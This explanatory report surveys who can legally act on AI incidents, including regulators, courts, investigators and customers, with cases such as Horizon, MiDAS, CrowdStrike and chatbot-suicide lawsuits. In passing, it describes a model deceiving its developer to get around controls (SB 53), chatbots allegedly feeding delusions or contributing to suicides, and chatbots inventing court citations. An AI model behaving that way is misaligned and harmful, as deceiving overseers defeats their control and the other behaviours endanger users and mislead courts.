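# Who has legal authority to act on an AI incident, and who does not

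## What does legal authority over an AI incident consist of?

Legal authority over an artificial intelligence (AI) incident is a power that the law gives a body to do a specific thing about it, such as order a fix or impose a penalty. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or comes close to it, through malfunction, misuse or conduct its developer did not intend. Examples include a recruitment program rejecting applicants because of their sex, and an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, breaking into somebody else's computer system. Engineers at the company that built the system, staff at the business that uses it, journalists and a judge with a related case may all hear about an incident, but few of them can do much about it. Authority over AI incidents is divided among different bodies, just as police officers have no general power to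 recall a car with faulty brakes and a vehicle regulator cannot send the manufacturer's directors to prison. An added difficulty with AI is that many of the laws are new and some do not yet apply. An enforcement gap exists when the people who know of a failure lack the power to act on it, or the people with the power do not know about it.

### Incidents and serious incidents

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a commonly used definition of an AI incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines it as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities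 or the environment. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and a company's financial loss counts as harm to property. A near miss, meaning an event that could plausibly have led to an incident, is classed separately as an "AI hazard".

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines a "serious incident" but not an ordinary one. Under point 49 of *Article 3*, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This list resembles the OECD's because Perset and Aranda drew on a draft of the European text, but the European threshold is much higher.

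Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that her blood test points to cancer, and she spends two anxious days before her doctor corrects the mistake. This is an AI incident by the OECD definition, because psychological harm is harm to health. It is very unlikely to be a serious incident under the AI Act, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes psychological illness only where it impairs significant life activities, such as day-to-day functioning. It is less clear which violations of rights qualify. The part of the Act's definition that covers rights does not include the word "serious", so on a literal reading one unlawful rejection of one job applicant would be enough. Under the Commission's narrower reading, only significant, large-scale interference with rights is reportable.

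These differences have legal effects because a definition can set the reporting threshold, the conditions under which a company must report an event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most policy definitions require harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes near misses. SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most capable AI models, covers several kinds of actual harm and one event that need not hurt anybody: a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

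### The separate powers

The mildest legal power over an AI incident is the power to receive reports. An authority with only this power depends on what companies choose to tell it. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is ten after a death and two after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

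A power to compel information lets officials choose the questions. The AI Act requires providers to compile records of how they tested a system and give them to an authority on a reasoned request, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the legal means of halting AI agents. The paper proposes that deployers, the organisations that use the system, should also have access to those records, which suggests that customers may know little about the software they use. Inspection is a stronger power because officials can enter a building or examine a system without relying on anyone else's account.

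Legal authority also includes the power to stop an AI system. The AI Act separates a withdrawal, which prevents further supply of a system, from a recall, which returns it to the provider, takes it out of service or disables it for customers who already have it. A withdrawal alone therefore leaves every installed copy of the software running. Having the power to stop a system does not guarantee that an authority will use it quickly. *The Law of Stop* notes that the Act sets a time limit for the company's corrective action but none for the authority's decision to demand it.

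The two main forms of punishment are civil penalties and criminal convictions. A civil penalty is a sum paid to the state without a criminal conviction. Some regulators can impose one themselves, while others have to ask a court. A prosecutor can bring a criminal charge, but only a court can convict. Neither form of punishment is mainly meant to compensate the injured person, who usually has to sue and obtain a settlement or a court award. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the AI Act contains no private right of action, so a citizen cannot sue a company simply for breaking the Act and must base the claim on some other law, such as negligence or product liability.

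Finally, some bodies may only recommend. They can investigate, publish and advise, and the recipient is free to disagree.

One body rarely holds all of these powers, and the type of body is a fair guide to which ones it has. A regulator supervises an industry or a kind of conduct continuously and can open a case on its own initiative, often with powers to inspect, halt and fine. A court has great power over the parties in front of it but has to wait for somebody to bring a case. A prosecutor decides whether to charge but cannot convict. An advisory body may be very well informed but cannot order anything. The members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, for example, come from civil society and business, and their role is to give advice. When the Forum met in Brussels on 16 November 2026, officials of the AI Office, the Commission's AI enforcement arm, briefed members on enforcement and recent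 AI incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### The limits of a power

Even a strong legal power applies only within its jurisdiction, and the most familiar limit on jurisdiction is subject matter. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and clinics in England, regulates providers of care, and a software company that sells to hospitals is not usually one. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model similarly excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. An accident inside a laboratory is therefore harder for European officials to act on than one in a product on sale.

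A legal power also applies only to certain persons and places. The reporting duty in Article 73 falls mainly on the provider, and the report goes to the authority in the member state where the incident occurred. If the provider does not know where it occurred, the report goes, under the Commission's draft guidance, to the authority in the member state where the deployer has its place of business.

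Legal authority over an incident also depends on when it happens. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it by amending the Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the new dates. The reporting duty will start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A provider whose system causes a serious incident in December 2026 therefore has no duty under Article 73 to report it.

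The last limit is proof, and how much is needed depends on the action. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a likely causal link between the system and the harm is enough to trigger a report. A claimant seeking damages in an English court must show that her version is more probable than not, and a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same computer logs could be enough proof for a report and a damages claim but not for a conviction.

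### An example: the hospital triage model

Suppose a hospital in England uses an AI model to rank emergency patients by urgency. After a software update, the model starts ranking people with unusual heart-attack symptoms too low. Over three weeks, several patients wait hours longer than they should. One dies, and two survive with lasting heart damage.

A nurse may well notice the incident before any software does. In a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The news then goes to the hospital's managers and the vendor that supplied the model. It may then reach the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety concerns in England, and the CQC. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices,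 has an interest if the model is one. A coroner will learn of the death if a doctor reports it, and the police may hear of it too. A civil court gets involved if the families sue, and someone may add the incident to a public database if a newspaper reports it.

| Body | Demand the logs? | Stop the model? | Punish? | Compensate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Its own; the vendor's if the contract allows | Yes, in its own departments | No | Can settle a claim |
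| Vendor | Already holds some | Yes, for all its customers | No | Can settle a claim |
| HSSIB | Yes, and can seize them | No | No | No |
| MHRA | Yes, if the model is a medical device | Yes, on the same condition | Can prosecute | No |
| CQC | Yes, from the hospital | Indirectly, through conditions on the hospital's registration | Can penalise or prosecute the hospital | No |
| Coroner | Yes, for the death under investigation | No | No | No |
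| Police and prosecutors | Yes, usually with a court's permission | No | Can bring charges | No |
| Civil court | Yes, in a case before it | Yes, by injunction | Rarely | Yes |
| Public incident database | No | No | No | No |

HSSIB probably has the best chance of finding out what went wrong. *How we investigate* explains that HSSIB's investigators can enter premises, seize items and compel people to speak, and that obstructing them is an offence. Under section 110 of the *Health and Care Act 2022*, the purpose of its investigations does not include assigning blame or determining civil or criminal liability. HSSIB addresses its safety recommendations to national organisations, not to the individual hospital, and asks for a reply within 90 days. It cannot enforce the recommendations, but if an organisation does not reply, it publishes the fact.

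The dead patient's family would get little direct help from HSSIB's file. The law protects the evidence from disclosure, with narrow exceptions such as a High Court order, and the final report is not usually admissible in legal proceedings. The family's solicitor would have to ask a civil court to make the hospital and the vendor produce the same logs. The coroner would have a reason to investigate the death but not the injuries of the two survivors, although the same fault injured all three patients.

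The hospital can switch the model off on the day the nurse speaks up, but that doesn't stop it at other hospitals with the same update. Only the vendor or the MHRA can readily reach all of them. Whether the MHRA acts in time depends on whether anyone tells it and whether the model is legally a medical device.

In Dublin the legal position would differ. The error closely matches one of the Commission's draft examples of indirect harm, in which an AI system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and the doctor misses a condition. Ireland's authorities could not rely on Article 73 in December 2026, because its reporting duty would not yet have begun. Even after it begins, the duty may not cover this death. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that emergency triage systems may qualify as medical devices under the Commission's draft classification guidelines. For medical devices,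 the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights. If the triage system qualified, the death would be reported under the EU's older device rules, possibly to a different office.

### Why the powers are apart

This separation is partly accidental, because legislators wrote the rules on devices, hospitals, inquests and data at different times for different purposes, without a triage model in mind. But some of it is deliberate. A prosecutor does not also act as judge, because the person who brings an accusation is badly placed to weigh it. HSSIB's lack of penalties is also deliberate. The reasoning, set out in MDU Journal, is that doctors will engage fully only if investigators cannot pass on what they say.

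Parliament had to decide how strict that separation should be. An earlier version of the legislation would have given coroners access to HSSIB's protected material. The government accepted an amendment that removed this access, according to *Sections 109-135; Schedules 13, 14 and 15*, a briefing from NHS Providers, the association of English health service trusts.

A 2025 government review recommended moving HSSIB's functions into the CQC, and ministers put the merger into a Health Bill. Patient safety managers objected that an investigator inside a regulator would face conflicts of interest and that staff would share less with it. The government dropped the plan in October 2026, as Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) describes. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet, updated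 on 22 October, confirms that HSSIB will keep its current status in legislation.

An investigator that cannot impose penalties is easier to defend in a system where the CQC and the MHRA can. For AI incidents in general, there is often no regulator with that power, and frequently no duty to report the incident to anyone. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) contains 105 records on the reporting of serious incidents. Of these, 78 are confirmed absences of a rule and 27 are provisions that require or recommend reporting. The United Kingdom has 44 provisions across the areas of governance that the paper maps, two of them on serious incidents. In the whole set, three provisions state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it, and two of those come from the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, has long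 had both. Companies must notify a named authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours, and the authority can fine those that fail to do so.

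## Why do courts see AI failures they cannot stop?

A court can enforce its orders with fines or prison, and few regulators have as much power over a company. But a court uses that power to settle a dispute between particular people, and it has no general duty to find the cause of a failure or warn others at risk from it. A judge may therefore see strong evidence that a system is faulty and close the case with the system still running.

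### How a lawsuit narrows a court's power

Anyone who sues in a US federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a software error in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had used a program that compared customers' names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers and wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches. Of the 8,185 people in the class, the Court let only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses claim damages over the false alerts. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert on file, but nobody outside the company had seen it. A near miss is therefore difficult to sue over unless the danger is imminent enough to justify an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it).

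The parties also choose which questions the court decides. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* contains seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. A jury could decide all seven without hearing whether the same model gives dangerous advice about medicines.

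If the plaintiff wins, the remedy usually goes to her alone. The defendant pays damages and can keep selling the product. In Trump v. CASA (2025), the US Supreme Court held that federal judges probably cannot issue injunctions broader than each plaintiff needs for complete relief. But a class action can cover thousands of people, and California's unfair competition law, which the Raines also invoke, lets a court order a business to change a practice for the benefit of the public. Before getting such an order, a plaintiff normally has to win, or persuade the judge early on that she is likely to win.

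Most lawsuits settle before a court decides who was right. The defendant pays an agreed sum, usually without admitting anything, and the judge dismisses the case. The evidence may also stay private. Each side in a US lawsuit must hand over relevant records in a process called discovery, but judges often let the parties keep those records confidential, so a regulator or another victim may never see them.

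Public bodies have a further defence, governmental immunity, which bars people from suing the state without its consent. Legislatures have consented to many kinds of claim, but often with short deadlines and limits on damages.

### The Post Office Horizon convictions

Horizon, a non-AI accounting system that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999, is the clearest example of courts handling the same software failure hundreds of times without recognising it. The Japanese company Fujitsu supplied and ran the system. Its users were mostly sub-postmasters, self-employed contractors who run local branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the standard contract made the sub-postmaster responsible for it (House of Lords Library, 2024).

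Some sub-postmasters covered the shortfalls from their savings. Others were prosecuted for theft, fraud or false accounting, often by the Post Office itself, since organisations in England and Wales can bring their own prosecutions. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, most of them between 1999 and 2015. In 2010 a judge in Guildford sent Seema Misra, who was pregnant, to prison for 15 months.

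A change in the law of evidence had made these cases easier to win. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform, concluded that the section served "no useful purpose", according to Law Gazette, and Parliament repealed it. That left a common law (judge-made) presumption that, in the Commission's 1997 wording, "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Commission meant this to include computers, according to the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' page *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020).

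In theory a defendant could rebut the presumption, but she needed evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, blamed Horizon for a shortfall of about £26,000 when the Post Office sued him. He could not afford a lawyer and represented himself. In 2007 the High Court found against him, and having to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

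The courts missed the pattern for several reasons. Each court saw the accounts of only one branch. Juries give no reasons, so a judge in one Crown Court learns nothing from a verdict in another. Many defendants pleaded guilty, so nobody tested the evidence against them. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in a Hampshire village, admitted false accounting and repaid £36,000 so that the Post Office would drop a theft charge. The Post Office had refused to accept a plea that blamed the computer.

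Only the Post Office, which was also the prosecutor, could see all the cases. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised it that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Lawyers for convicted sub-postmasters did not receive that advice until late 2020. The House of Lords Library notes that by 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly had already reported on sub-postmasters who complained about Horizon and then faced prosecution, bankruptcy and jail. The magazine had no power to reopen convictions, and the prosecutions continued.

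Bates v Post Office finally brought the cases together. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in north Wales in 2003, led 555 claimants in a group action in the High Court. Because they sued as a group, the judge, Peter Fraser, could order disclosure about the whole Horizon system and hold a trial on it. In December 2019 he found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Post Office had settled with the claimants for £57.75 million a few days earlier, but he published the judgment anyway because the trial was over and the judgment was ready. If the parties had settled a year earlier, he would have had no finding about Horizon to publish.

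Even then, Fraser could not clear anyone, because a civil judge has no power to quash a criminal conviction. He also could not bring charges over the evidence Fujitsu's staff had given in earlier trials, so he sent his concerns to the Director of Public Prosecutions. The convicted had to go to the criminal appeal courts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Still, fewer than 100 people had cleared their names by the time Parliament took up the matter in 2024, according to Solicitors Journal's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill will do little to salvage damaged reputations* (2024).

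Parliament overturned the verdicts itself through the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024*, which quashed a whole category of convictions on 24 May 2024 without individual appeals. It covers prosecutions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland for offences such as theft and false accounting, allegedly committed between 1996 and 2018 by people working in branches that used Horizon. It excludes convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered. Scotland passed its own Act shortly afterwards. By the end of November 2024, officials had assessed 875 people and identified 561 with at least one conviction quashed by the Act. *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act becomes law*, from Post Office Scandal, reports that they could claim at least £600,000 each. Ministers accepted that the law might also clear some guilty people, a risk that a court deciding one appeal at a time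 does not have to take.

The Act did not change the presumption about computers. The Ministry of Justice began a review with *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence that closed in April 2025. A few months later, the courts' own software came under suspicion. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, describes a bug in the court service's IT that caused evidence to disappear or appear lost, and accuses the service of a cover-up. The presumption would be even harder to rebut for a machine-learning system, because even its developer may be unable to explain a particular output.

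### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In Michigan, people wrongly accused of unemployment fraud could not easily sue. From October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to look for fraud in benefit claims. The program flagged differences between claimants' and employers' records and sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people had stopped checking. It treated a failure to reply as an admission of fraud. The agency then demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the sum, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect it.

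MiDAS accused about 40,000 people of fraud. The agency reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made with no human involvement and reversed 93% of them. The error rate was lower, though still high, for accusations in which staff took part.

Grant Bauserman and two other claimants sued in 2015. The state first argued that they had missed the six-month deadline for giving notice of a claim, and a lower court agreed. The Michigan Supreme Court revived the case in 2019 and sent it back for a decision on whether the state constitution gave the workers any right to damages. Michigan Court of Appeals (2020) decided that it did, and the agency appealed again.

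In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, decided on 26 July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the workers' claim by four votes to three. The majority held that a person can recover money from the state for a violation of constitutional rights unless the constitution leaves enforcement of that right to another branch of government, or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. Governmental immunity is no defence to such a claim, as the Institute for Justice's *Michigan* page explains. The ruling was unusually generous, and the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) contrasts it with *Egbert v. Boule*, in which the US Supreme Court had almost closed off equivalent claims under the federal constitution a few weeks earlier. Whether a citizen can recover damages from a state for an automated accusation therefore depends heavily on which state made it.

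The courts had spent seven years deciding whether the workers could sue, and had not yet held a trial on how MiDAS worked. They had not stopped it either, and the agency had given up fully automated fraud findings in 2015, while other litigation was under way. In October 2022, three months after the ruling, the state agreed to pay $20 million. Divided equally among 40,000 people, that is $500 each before legal fees, on top of the refunds the agency had already made. Like the class action over Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, the case ended without a verdict.

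### Sanctions for invented citations

Judges move much faster when the AI failure is in a document filed in their own court. Chatbots sometimes invent legal cases, including names and quotations, and people paste them into court papers. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions that deal with this. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to an analysis of the American entries by the legal-data company Vaquill (2026).

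The total includes more than punished lawyers. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587, and many entries record only a warning. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose murder appeal included police testimony that ChatGPT had made up. Judges can also go well beyond a fine. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

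None of the limits described above prevents a judge from acting when a lawyer cites a case that does not exist. The judge needs neither an injured claimant nor a request. The lawyer signed the document and is answerable to the court for it, and looking up the case is enough to show that it is missing.

The company that sold the software is usually absent from the case, and the judge has no need to bring it in. For 466 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers, the database lists the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". When a lawyer told one federal appeals court that she had used CoCounsel, a product sold to law firms, the judges warned that such tools still carry risks and dealt with the lawyer. This is reasonable, because a lawyer must check her sources however she found them. Sanctioning her protects the court from the next bad filing, but it does not correct the product. If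 one research tool misled fifty lawyers in fifty courts, each judge would see one careless lawyer, much as each judge in the Horizon cases saw what looked like one dishonest sub-postmaster. The nearest thing to a central record is a database that one researcher maintains.

### The chatbot-harm suits

Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide do name the developer. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company's Character.AI service lets users talk with invented characters. Garcia also sued its two founders and Google, which had rehired them. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution.

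The defendants settled this and four similar cases in January 2026, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. No jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, or whether Google shared responsibility for a product it did not run. No appeal court reviewed Conway's view of products and speech. Other lawyers can cite her ruling, but other judges don't have to follow it.

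Raine v. OpenAI, which Adam Raine's parents filed in San Francisco in August 2025, is still going. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped it with other suits under a California procedure for bringing similar suits from different counties before one judge. By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) includes an interview with Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father who filed one of the newest cases and whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026.

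Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless, but a person harmed by a service generally has to prove negligence. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service. The families reply that its defects lie in design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Earlier rulings on social media, which National Law Review compares, differ. In 2023 a California state judge decided that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state declined to classify whole platforms and asked whether each disputed feature was a product.

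Coordinating cases gives one judge a view across them that no judge had of Horizon before Bates, but it does not reach every case. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and his mother's estate sued in state court. In April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, ruled that the state suit was not a reason to dismiss the federal one, so two courts may examine the same conversations and reach different conclusions. Eight state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the eight complaints, though each state had filed its own.

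### What litigation can force into the open

A strong argument for litigation is that it can make a company disclose facts it would rather keep private and compensate the people it hurt. One example is the suits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and she had opened another. In the first seven suits, filed in San Francisco in April, the plaintiffs allege that the company had flagged the banned account for "gun violence activity and planning", Michigan Public (2026) reported.

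OpenAI asked the court to keep the shooter's chat logs secret, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and a US statute on stored communications. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused. The police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. She ordered the logs' release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives and some narrow redactions, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). One of her reasons for refusing a blanket seal was that the magazine Mother Jones had already published parts of the logs. The order will still give the public a fuller record than unnamed sources could.

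The company's internal documents may matter more than the chat logs. Lawyers in the coordinated California cases are likely to demand safety evaluations, evidence of known risks and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. National Law Review expects the main dispute to be over these documents. A claimant can get a judge to order the company to hand them over, while an outside researcher can only ask for them.

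Lawsuits can also bring compensation, but claimants may receive little of it. Of the £57.75 million that the Post Office paid in Bates, about £46 million went to legal costs and the company that had funded the case. The remaining sum of about £12 million came to roughly £20,000 for each claimant, and they received larger sums only when the government set up further schemes. Without the funder, there might have been no trial. A claimant whose loss is small, or who cannot trace it to an algorithm, will rarely find anyone to fund a trial.

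Lawsuits can also change a product before any judgment. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters that November. Both companies were also under pressure from politicians and the press, so the suits may be only part of the reason. No court ordered either change, so each company could reverse its own unless a settlement prevents it.

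## What can a customer do when a vendor's system fails?

A customer can act on a failure much faster than a court can, because it can switch the system off and stop paying for it without a judge's permission. But most of the customer's powers come from a contract, which binds only the parties who agreed to it.

### What a contract gives the buyer

Contracts for software and professional services usually let the buyer withhold payment for work that falls short of the agreed standard, inspect the vendor's records under an audit clause, terminate after a serious breach, and claim damages for its losses. These powers depend on the contract's terms. An audit clause that covers invoices and security certificates may not cover a model's test results. A buyer that paid for the year in advance has no payment to withhold, and one that terminates without good grounds is itself in breach. The US government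 can end a contract more easily than most buyers, because its contracts normally let it terminate "for convenience", without any fault by the vendor, as long as it pays for the work done and some of the costs of stopping.

A liability clause often limits the damages a customer can recover. Vendors commonly cap what they will pay at about a year's fees and exclude lost profits. Suppose the English hospital with the faulty triage model paid its vendor £150,000 a year under such a cap, then spent £2 million re-examining patients. It could recover at most £150,000. The dead patient's family never agreed to the cap, so it does not limit their own negligence claim against the vendor. But they cannot use the hospital's audit clause unless the contract gives them that right, which vendors' standard terms usually rule out.

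Vendors have a reasonable argument for capping their liability. A company that charges thousands of customers a modest fee could not survive compensating all of them in full for one bad update, and it would have to charge much more to cover that risk.

### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed more than eight million computers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. The cause was an ordinary programming error, not an AI failure, but AI vendors sell on similar contract terms. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Gizmodo reports that Delta estimates its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, although it saved $50 million on fuel.

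Delta sued in a Georgia state court that October. It alleged that CrowdStrike had cut corners on testing, according to ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, had already said that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions of dollars, less than 2% of Delta's figure. Delta's best way around the cap is to prove gross negligence, an extreme lack of care, because Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse it.

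In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let the gross negligence claim proceed, citing Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. She also allowed a computer trespass claim but narrowed the fraud claim, and Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Ellerbe reportedly acknowledged the liability cap, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, so Delta could win and still collect little. Ilia Kolochenko, a security expert, told Security Management that caps usually leave a plaintiff with a nominal victory that costs more in legal fees than it brings in. CrowdStrike has also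 sued Delta, and nobody has reported a verdict or settlement.

Delta had to answer to its own passengers and regulator for an outage that began with its vendor, CrowdStrike. The passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, brought a class action against the airline over refunds, as ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit* describes. The US Department of Transportation, which supervises airlines, investigated why Delta had taken longer than its rivals to recover and looked into reports of children stranded alone at airports, according to Fortune (2024).

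### Deloitte's partial refund

A buyer with a smaller claim can sometimes settle it by letter. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the IT system behind automated welfare penalties. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic works that did not exist and made errors in summarizing a court case.

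The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations did not notice the errors in Deloitte's work. On 22 August a journalist passed on a welfare academic's concerns, and Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, demanded an explanation from Deloitte by the end of the day. The department's *Documents released under FOI* contains the emails and letters. On 2 September Deloitte told the Department of Finance that generative AI had probably contributed to the errors and that the employment department knew their cause. Rishniw replied that nobody had told her department about the AI. The department had approved AI tools for analysing computer code, but Deloitte had also used generative AI to complete citations and summarise the court case.

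Rishniw argued that the contract's final payment was for a report that met professional quality standards, and that this report had not. On 8 September she asked for the instalment of A$97,587.11 back. Deloitte repaid it, about 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department published a corrected report on 3 October, Region reported, and Deloitte (2025) apologised eleven days later. The firm maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings.

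Senators from the Australian Greens thought the refund was far too small. Their press release, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), adds that the Finance Department had also discovered the errors through the media. But a larger claim would have been harder to win. The department that bought the report would probably have had to show that the corrected version was worth much less than it had paid, and an Australian professional standards scheme limits Deloitte's liability. The department got the refund within about seven weeks, without a lawsuit. Deloitte's other clients would still have to check their own reports.

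### Exclusion from public contracts

Governments can go further than private customers and refuse to buy from a company at all. In the United States, a suspension is a temporary ban during an investigation or court case, and a debarment is a ban for a fixed period, generally up to three years. Both normally apply across all federal agencies. Under federal procurement rules, officials may use these bans only to protect the government, not to punish, so they consider whether the company can be trusted now. A vendor that has dismissed the people responsible and improved its controls may avoid a ban even after serious misconduct.

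Agencies issued more than a thousand debarments a year around 2020. The government's annual reports count them by agency, not industry, so they give no total for technology vendors. The best-known technology cases were about honesty. In 2003 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed debarring the telephone company MCI, formerly WorldCom, after a huge accounting fraud, but dropped the proposal months later. In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended IBM for about a week while investigating whether its staff had improperly obtained information about a bid. The rules also allow debarment for wilfully failing to perform a contract or for a record of bad work, but agencies are unlikely to debar a large vendor whose software fails once.

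The UK had no central list of banned suppliers until the Procurement Act 2023 took effect in February 2025. Under the Act, a minister can investigate a supplier and add it to a debarment list if a ground for exclusion applies and the problem is continuing or likely to recur. For the most serious grounds, such as certain criminal convictions, public buyers must then reject the supplier. For others, including professional misconduct and poor performance, they may decide whether to reject it. The list had no entries in the Act's first months. The first investigations ministers announced were into seven companies criticised over the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and none was a technology vendor.

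### Fujitsu after the Horizon judgment

A supplier can keep selling on a large scale after a public failure, as Fujitsu did. Public Finance reported in February 2024 that three public bodies had held more than £3.4 billion of contracts with the company since the High Court's 2019 findings on Horizon, including £1.4 billion awarded after the judgment. City AM's *Fujitsu won £4.9bn in contracts since 2019* gives a broader count of £4.9 billion, based on government documents.

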